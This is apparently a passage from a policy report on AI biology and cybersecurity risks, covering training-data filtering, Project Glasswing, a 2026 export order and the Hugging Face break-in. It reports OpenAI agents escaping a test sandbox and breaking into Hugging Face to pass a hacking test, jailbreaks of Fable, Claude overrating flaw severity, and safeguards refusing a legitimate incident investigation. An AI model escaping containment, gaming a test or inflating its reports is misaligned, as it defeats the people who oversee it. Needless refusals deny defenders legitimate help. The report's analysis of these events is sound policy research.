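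Maiwald and colleagues avoided that problem by training each model in two versions, one on all known proteins and one without viral proteins. Their study, published in October 2026, used ESM-2, a common design for protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score for ranking mutations by 0.124 on 31 tests of viral proteins and did not change it on 186 tests of other proteins.

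The gap on viral proteins grew with model size because the filtered models improved less. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on these proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. Scores on other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way.

Maiwald and colleagues then gave the filtered models the missing data. This restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. They judge filtering to be "moderately effective" and "not durable". The missing data is easy to get for protein models, because most known sequences are in public databases.

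The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and the researchers think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Between their two largest models, the cost rose very roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their biggest would cost about $8,000 at most. That might deter a hobbyist, but an organized group could afford it.

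The result is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Most of the loss at the largest size came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. The scores measure predictions about proteins, and no accepted method estimates from a drop in such a score how much less likely someone is to make a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues did each training run once, on a single type of model, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

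More encouragingly, when the researchers left out only some families of viruses, the model was mostly weak on those families and kept its ability on the rest. Protein models seem to need data from a family to become good at it. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access either to the models or to the data that could restore the missing abilities. It would be hard to control sequences that have been public for decades, but more practical to control measurements that a laboratory has not yet released.

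### Vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge

Roland and colleagues start from the fact that making vaccines and making biological weapons require overlapping knowledge. A model that predicts how mutations change a viral protein could help a vaccine designer choose a target that the virus cannot easily alter. Prototype vaccines for whole virus families, which CEPI supports, depend on the kind of knowledge that filters for hazardous biology remove.

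A narrow filter still hurts researchers who study human disease. Maiwald and colleagues removed only the viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the training entries. The resulting performance loss on viral proteins was more than 60% as large as when they removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. The narrow filter is clearly better for people who study plant viruses or the viruses of bacteria, but nearly all of the harm it does falls on people who study human disease.

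A filtered chatbot can also mislead its users. When someone asked one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models about bone cysts, it described them as a type of bacteria. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model, so a developer could train a filtered model to respond that it cannot help. But a nurse in a small clinic with no other expert to ask would still lose useful medical help.

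Some researchers can restore what filtering removed. If restoring a protein model costs less than $80, a virology laboratory with a competent programmer can do it in a day or so. But a skilled attacker can do the same, so filtering restricts access by skill rather than intention. It mostly stops novices, whose main difficulty in the 2025 laboratory trial was the physical work. A single skilled person could also publish a restored model, which novices could then use without that skill.

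Roland and colleagues, most of them at the AI company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, propose a way to preserve hazardous knowledge for people with a legitimate use for it. Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be extremely expensive, so they add small modules to one model and train it to store what it learns about each sensitive subject in that subject's module. Deleting a module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained without that subject. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and give vetted researchers access to the complete version.

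One test of this method used a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialized code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and it took one training run instead of five, which cut the training cost to a fifth. The method also works better than filtering when the data is poorly labeled. When half of the training data had no labels, the filtered models learned much of the forbidden subject from unlabeled documents, while in the modular model much of that learning ended up in the module.

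The evidence on durability is more limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted subjects with only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they say a better-equipped attacker should expect partial success. The complete model could also be stolen if the computers that hold it are not secure.

Keeping the knowledge outside the model may be simpler than using special modules. O'Brien and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use text in its prompt, which becomes an advantage when the model is closed. The company can connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. This does not help a virologist who relies on open models because her university cannot pay for a closed one or her country has no access to it.

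### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has worked badly for toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any part of that data. Hacking skill seems closer to the second group, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

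Much of that skill is ordinary programming. A web developer learns to check a customer's permissions on the company's server, not in the customer's browser, because customers can alter anything that runs in their browser. The same lesson shows an attacker where to look for mistakes. A filter that removed every such explanation would remove much of what programmers write about bugs, and the resulting model would write less secure software.

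Biology also differs from software in what an attacker needs to know. Someone trying to make a known virus needs information that has already been written down, so there are documents to remove from the training data. The most valuable software flaws are those nobody has found yet, so no document describes them. A model finds them by reading code and reasoning about how it could fail, and an attacker can put that code in the prompt. Filtering failed in *Deep Ignorance* when the prompt supplied the relevant information.

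Roland and colleagues trained the cybersecurity module in their experiment on security research papers, while the main part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of security papers. They did not test whether it also became worse at finding software flaws, so the experiment does not show that deleting a module removes that ability. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

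A developer could still leave out some material, such as collections of ready-made attack programs. That might slow down an unskilled attacker trying to break into an old, unpatched system, the kind of target Murphy and Stone worry about. But security staff use the same collections to check their own systems, and any model that can search the web could find them.

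## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: does cybersecurity favor attackers?

Claude Mythos Preview learned to break into computers without being trained specifically to do so. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at repairing software. A developer can hardly filter out an ability that arises this way, so Anthropic restricted the whole model. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, and that selected organizations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software through a program called Project Glasswing.

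Claude Mythos Preview provides a test, which biology lacks, of the claim that giving defenders the same model as attackers does not close the gap between them. Defenders got this model first, and there are public counts of what they did with it.

### Why Anthropic kept the model from the public

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but very bad at building exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested it on flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the browser's outer defenses, so these exploits alone could not have taken over anyone's computer. But Anthropic engineers with no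 security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release. Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and agrees that the model was a major advance in this skill.

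Whether Mythos Preview was also a major advance in finding flaws is disputed. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, however, since the searcher already knows there is something to find. Mozilla's experience suggests that it was a major advance. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and, two Firefox versions later, 271 that Mythos Preview had found, though by then Mozilla had also built better tools for directing the models.

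Anthropic's main argument for holding back Claude Mythos Preview was that defenders needed time. *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that cybersecurity abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and said Anthropic wanted defenders to get to work before that happened. By June, Anthropic was predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It added that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

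### Who got access

The launch partners were eleven outside organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software security.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Even so, it thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would eventually need the strongest tools.

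At first, confidentiality agreements limited what Glasswing members could tell others. According to Tech Brew, the partners had asked for these agreements, and Anthropic later loosened them so that members could share findings and advice with other companies and the public. Glasswing was an emergency arrangement with about 50 organizations. On 6 October 2026, within six months of its start, Anthropic announced a larger, standing program with three levels of access for qualified security professionals, and said that Glasswing members would move into a level called Specialized Access.

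### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests of the model on a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

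By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the difference between the two models is due to ability or chance. But the institute also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, judged by the time human experts need. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models were well above that trend.

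The simulated networks were easy targets because the model started inside them, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly protected company systems once it has access, but that it can't tell from these tests whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The Decoder makes the same point about GPT-5.5.

### 271 flaws in Firefox

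Mozilla has published more about its work than any other defender. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. In April, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

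A high rating does not mean that a criminal could have used the flaw, because Mozilla seldom builds exploits to check and assumes that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable with enough effort. One serious flaw is also usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website inside a restricted process that an attacker has to break out of too. The logs show that Mythos Preview tried many times to escape this process by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years, and failed each time because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

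Mozilla could do this because it controls the code and has the staff. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, while others sorted reports, tested patches and managed releases, and they worked long days for months. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings could get the same model and a similar list of flaws, but most of those flaws would still be unfixed a year later.

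### Why attackers might gain

The traditional argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to close them all. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla agrees that security has been "offensively-dominant" until now, because a large program has too many places to attack for anyone to defend them all. Mozilla's goal had been to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. If AI makes exploits cheap, that protection disappears for any program that still has unfixed flaws.

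Attackers also have less to check. They can confirm that an exploit works by running it, and if it crashes the target by mistake, the target's owner bears the damage. A patch has to close the flaw without breaking anything customers rely on, so the developer has to test it, and a hospital or factory may have to test it again before installing it. A model can write a patch in minutes, but testing it takes people and often a spare machine.

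Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that turning this kind of public information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that a model now does it alone, faster and more cheaply. Customers who install the patch at once are safer, but those who wait three months are worse off than before it came out, because more people now know about the flaw. Every large round of fixes therefore widens the gap in security between people who update promptly and people who don't.

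Murphy and Stone add that an attack needs only a computer, not a laboratory or materials that a government could control. They also think fear of arrest has held hackers back, partly because investigators recognize a group by its habits, such as how it builds its tools. Attacks written by a model would presumably show fewer of those habits.

### Why defenders might gain

Defenders can run a model on a new feature and fix the flaws it finds before attackers see them. Mozilla plans to scan each change automatically as its programmers make it. Commercial software developers also used to have a large advantage because only they had the source code, while outsiders had to study the finished program. That advantage is shrinking because Mythos Preview can also work from finished programs, and it never existed for open-source software.

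One patch can also protect everyone who uses a program. Mozilla writes each fix once and sends it to every copy of Firefox, while an attacker has to get into each target separately. Mozilla argues that attackers have relied on flaws that people can find but machines can't, because they could spend months of expert work on a single discovery. If machines can find every flaw cheaply, that work no longer gives attackers an advantage. Mozilla had seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it concludes that the flaws are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all."

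This matches the scaling result, in which more searching helps attackers at first and defenders later. Mozilla's work on Firefox doesn't confirm it yet, since Mozilla says it hasn't found all of the browser's flaws. Mozilla also warns that programs written largely by AI could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as models find them.

Finally, an attack on an organization takes many steps, and a defender who notices any of them may be able to stop the rest. Suppose the defender has the same chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulation, and that one detection ends the attack. With a 2% chance per step, the attacker gets through unnoticed 52% of the time. This falls to 19% with a 5% chance and 3% with a 10% chance. Under these assumptions, even mediocre monitoring can stop most attacks, provided that somebody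 responds before the next step, which a model may take within seconds.

The calculation favors the defender when the attacker is after one particular company. But a criminal who will take money from any company can try ten, and at 5% per step has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

In 2025, Andrew Lohn reviewed these arguments for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Lohn finds no single answer for cyberattacks in general. He thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, by using their power to delay and obstruct an intruder, but only if AI does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with faster discovery of flaws. They could also lose the advantage, he writes. For example, companies may add AI components that are themselves easy to attack, or remove the manual controls that keep a plant running during an attack.

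Older research on cyber conflict gives some reason to doubt that attackers gain as much from AI as the tests suggest. In 2021 the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that hackers can rarely make an operation fast, damaging and well controlled at once, since speeding it up or aiming for more damage makes discovery and accidents more likely. AI helps with speed, but AISI's simulations can't show whether it also helps with control, because attackers in them face no consequences for making a lot of noise.

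### Maintained software

Both lists of arguments are right about some part of cybersecurity. The evidence favors defenders most clearly for software that has a paid security team and updates itself, such as a major browser. Hendrycks and colleagues exempted Chrome from their argument for this reason, and there are now figures for Firefox. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that the technology favors defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly, as Mozilla can.

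Fuzzers are programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. When they became widespread, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues say attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defense, and large open-source projects run them constantly. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders in the same way, after a transition that may favor attackers if the leading laboratories release models carelessly.

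### Old and embedded systems

The evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage when machines are patched late, and better models will probably increase it, because an attacker can use a newly found flaw at once. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used in May. The worm still disrupted dozens of British hospital trusts and infected some 200,000 computers worldwide, most of which ran a version of Windows for which the patch had been available for two months.

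Operators can also take a machine off the internet, isolate it from the office network, or monitor its traffic. These measures work regardless of which flaw an attacker has found, much as clean air protects against any airborne virus, but they are also slow to install. The June expansion of Glasswing included companies that supply power and water systems. These companies can now find and fix flaws in their products, but their customers still have to shut something down to install the fixes.

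A short restriction helps these systems least, because the attacker's advantage lasts longest there and six months of preparation changes little. If Anthropic is right that rivals will have comparable models within a year, a plant that replaces its controllers every 20 years will still be running nearly all of its current ones when the restriction stops mattering.

### Small organizations

The evidence here leans toward attackers, but with less certainty. AISI's simulated network was small and undefended, as many real companies' networks are. Murphy and Stone describe slow patching, and the British survey they cite found that only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies tend to raise security spending only after a successful attack, so many will be unprepared if, as Murphy and Stone expect, AI ends the shortage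 of skilled attackers.

This is still a forecast. Murphy and Stone infer it from the economics of crime, and tests on a simulated network don't measure how many real victims there are. Small organizations also run mostly software made by others, so they benefit when suppliers fix it. Automatic updates and someone to turn on two-factor authentication would matter much more to them than access to Mythos Preview. After testing the model, AISI mostly advised organizations to take steps like these.

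### Fraud

Fraud works by deceiving people, so patching software does little to stop it. In a 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. When AI researched and wrote the emails without help, 54% of recipients clicked on a link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked on a link in ordinary junk mail. The same year, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

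Evidence that AI helps defenders is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in the program stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. AI seems to help scammers more, at least until banks and employers change their procedures. For example, requiring a call back to a known number before sending a large sum protects against even a perfect imitation of the boss's voice.

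Restricting the most capable model would do little to reduce this problem. The 2024 experiment used models that are now long out of date, so anyone can already produce convincing messages. The harm is large in total but consists of many separate losses, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider restriction debatable in such cases.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the pace of security work now depends on how fast people can verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast anyone can find them. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

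More is publicly known about Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic first sends a candidate flaw to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report for the program's maintainers. Maintainers can also ask for unchecked reports. Many are volunteers already tired of AI-written reports about flaws that don't exist, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

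The table compares two sets of Anthropic's counts. The earlier set comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quotes the company's public tally. The later set comes from the latest update of the tally itself (Anthropic, 2026). The bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
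|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The number waiting for a patch tripled, a real example of Faghani's overloaded queue. At three a day, clearing the November backlog would take more than three and a half years, even if nobody reported anything new.

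The backlog is somewhat overstated. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. Many of the reports were also recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But the queue of possible flaws awaiting outside review is larger. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidates by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. They judged 94% of those to be real.

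### How serious the flaws are

Independent checks have been less favorable than Anthropic's own. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026) examined its records for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed 202. Eighteen flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

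In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The contractors may have judged each flaw in isolation, while a maintainer knows whether anyone uses the affected code in a dangerous way. By May, the outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and had confirmed 62% of them as high or critical. Because the samples differ, these figures don't show how much Claude exaggerates, but headline totals based on its own ratings probably overstate the danger substantially.

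Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is standard practice, and publishing them would help attackers. But without those details, outsiders cannot check the company's main justification for restricting the model until long after the decision.

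### What the queue means for withholding a model

Defenders must work through thousands of candidate flaws, discard the false ones, and write, test and distribute patches for the rest, whereas an attacker needs only a few flaws that work against one target. While defenders have a long backlog, a widely available model that builds exploits well would help attackers more than defenders. This is the best argument for what Anthropic did, and it depends more on the state of patching worldwide than on the model itself.

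The value of the delay also depends on how much people fix in the meantime. Seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Firefox's developers used the time well, but for much of the remaining software, the head start was running out with most of the work undone. GPT-5.5 had matched the first AISI result within about a month.

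Giving the model to more people who search for flaws would mainly lengthen the queue. Funding reviewers and maintainers would shorten it, and Anthropic said in June that it was shifting its support in that direction. In the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code. By its count, this weaker model led to over twenty times as many patches as the open-source program had achieved by the same date, although the company did not say how serious those flaws were.

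That comparison weakens the usual complaint that tiered access deprives ordinary defenders of tools they need, since they can already find more flaws with public models than most of them can fix. The complaint is stronger for repair, because many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check software before release, while volunteers outside the program do that work with weaker tools. Schneier suggests sharing much more information about what the models find, without necessarily sharing the models. This would help those volunteers and carry little risk once patches are out.

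The backlog of unreported flaws is itself a security risk. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the firms' reviews. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anyone who stole the list would learn of real, unpatched weaknesses in software that much of the internet depends on, without needing Mythos Preview to find them.

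## When restrictions reach defenders too: the June 2026 export order and the Hugging Face break-in

Project Glasswing gave defenders a model that attackers could not get, but in the summer of 2026 two restrictions meant for attackers kept models from defenders instead. Both cases test the fifth premise, that limiting distribution keeps a capability from attackers without unacceptable drawbacks.

### The order of 12 June

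On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, which went to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to obtain a license before giving either version to a foreign national anywhere. The order covered foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

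Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

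Neither power fitted the case well. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had advised that using software over the internet was not an export. Someone who uses a closed model sees its replies but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on a huge number of replies, a process called distillation. But a skilled person can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the export rules still let companies share finished programs with foreigners inside the United States. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

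The order was also much broader than the threat the law describes. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a reason to keep a model from people who might work for those services, but Lutnick's order kept it from everyone in Canada and Japan too.

### The case for the order and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, so the public learned the reasons mainly from officials who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called the administration on 11 June with a report that its researchers had jailbroken the model, meaning they had gotten around its safeguards. At least five other companies also called. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on 12 June officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.

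Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Anthropic had earlier given a foreign company with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any threat of export controls. Officials also thought Anthropic should have fixed the problem Amazon warned about or paused access, instead of dismissing the warning. One official said any model at Mythos' level should go through the administration first so the government could strengthen its own defenses. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

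Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic conceded that probably no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring users. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It did not object to the government having power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

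The two sides disagreed most about what Amazon had found. According to people familiar with the report, cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the jailbreak got Fable to write proofs of concept, which are programs that show a flaw is real by exploiting it. Security teams routinely write them, but they are also a step toward an attack. Skill at building exploits was a main reason for holding back Mythos Preview. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and found only the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. She is a respected specialist, but Anthropic had brought her in. If she and Anthropic are right that other public models could do the same, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers.

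### Why everyone lost access

By about 10 p.m. on 12 June, nobody outside Anthropic could use either version. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners on short notice. Many people use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a foreign employee's request can reach a model through a coding tool or an automated agent without the employee logging in to Anthropic. To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of the person behind every request.

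On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. This sequence made sense only because Lutnick had stopped relying on citizenship alone and was now choosing organizations he trusted.

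Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but kept the right to reimpose them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

### What defenders lost in 18 days

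Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. According to SC Media, they called the models good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, named other models that could do the same work, and warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, replied that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

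Korman has a point, because if other models could do the same work, defenders lost little by switching to one. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much. Organizations that relied on Mythos 5 lost more, and Axios reports that the shutdown stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Nobody appears to have published a count of flaws that went unfixed or attacks that went unnoticed during those 18 days.

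The longer-term effects could be more serious but are harder to measure. Moussouris thinks that any fix for the reported jailbreak would make the model less useful to defenders, and companies that fear another shutdown may preemptively remove abilities that defenders use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it initially gave access only to vetted partners, at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to secure its own AI. If allies switch to models that Washington cannot cut off, later restrictions would not reach them, even if better designed.

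### Refusals during a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted an AI model to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log was full of real attack commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus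 and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports two stronger conclusions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission." He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his company is built around open models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's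 former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

The refusals seem to have done Hugging Face little harm, because it had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. A hospital or town council with the same log would probably have had neither. So the case is good evidence that safeguards which judge only the text of a request will block defenders, but it does not show how much harm this does. The case is also unusual because the attacker was a group of models that OpenAI was running itself, including an internal prototype. Limiting distribution to outsiders would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

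### Vetting the user instead of the request

A filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker when both send the same text, but a company that has already checked who they are can treat them differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both run tiered access programs based on this principle.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced an early version of trusted access in February. In August the company expanded its Daybreak program into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has filters that screen requests, and OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the filters for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

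OpenAI tested the versions on its own set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The public version completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. The test covers the more offensive end of security work, so Blue's low score doesn't mean it would fail an investigator like Hugging Face's. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors what they do, and has them attest that their work is authorized. Since September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal.

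Anthropic's public models will review code, find flaws in a user's own source code and patch known problems, but may block malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three tiers of access to people who need more.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
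| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

In July the program covered only Opus and Sonnet, so approval might have helped Hugging Face with Opus but not with Fable. The company would have needed approval before the attack, since even two days is a long wait while an intruder is moving through the servers. Members must also normally let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, which is awkward for an investigator whose log contains stolen passwords.

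### Who gets left out

Small firms have the most trouble with the upper tiers. A little-known testing company that wants Red Team Access has to show that it has been registered for at least a year, has done recent work for clients and employs two testers with recognized certificates, so a consultant who works alone cannot qualify. The company also needs background checks and control over its employees' devices.

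Even the lowest tier requires an organization to use two-factor authentication, which most businesses in the British survey cited by Murphy and Stone did not have. Those businesses rarely need to analyze malware themselves, so they depend on suppliers and security companies that get access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets firms such as Cisco and CrowdStrike put its models into their products. Small companies may benefit, but they will have to buy those products.

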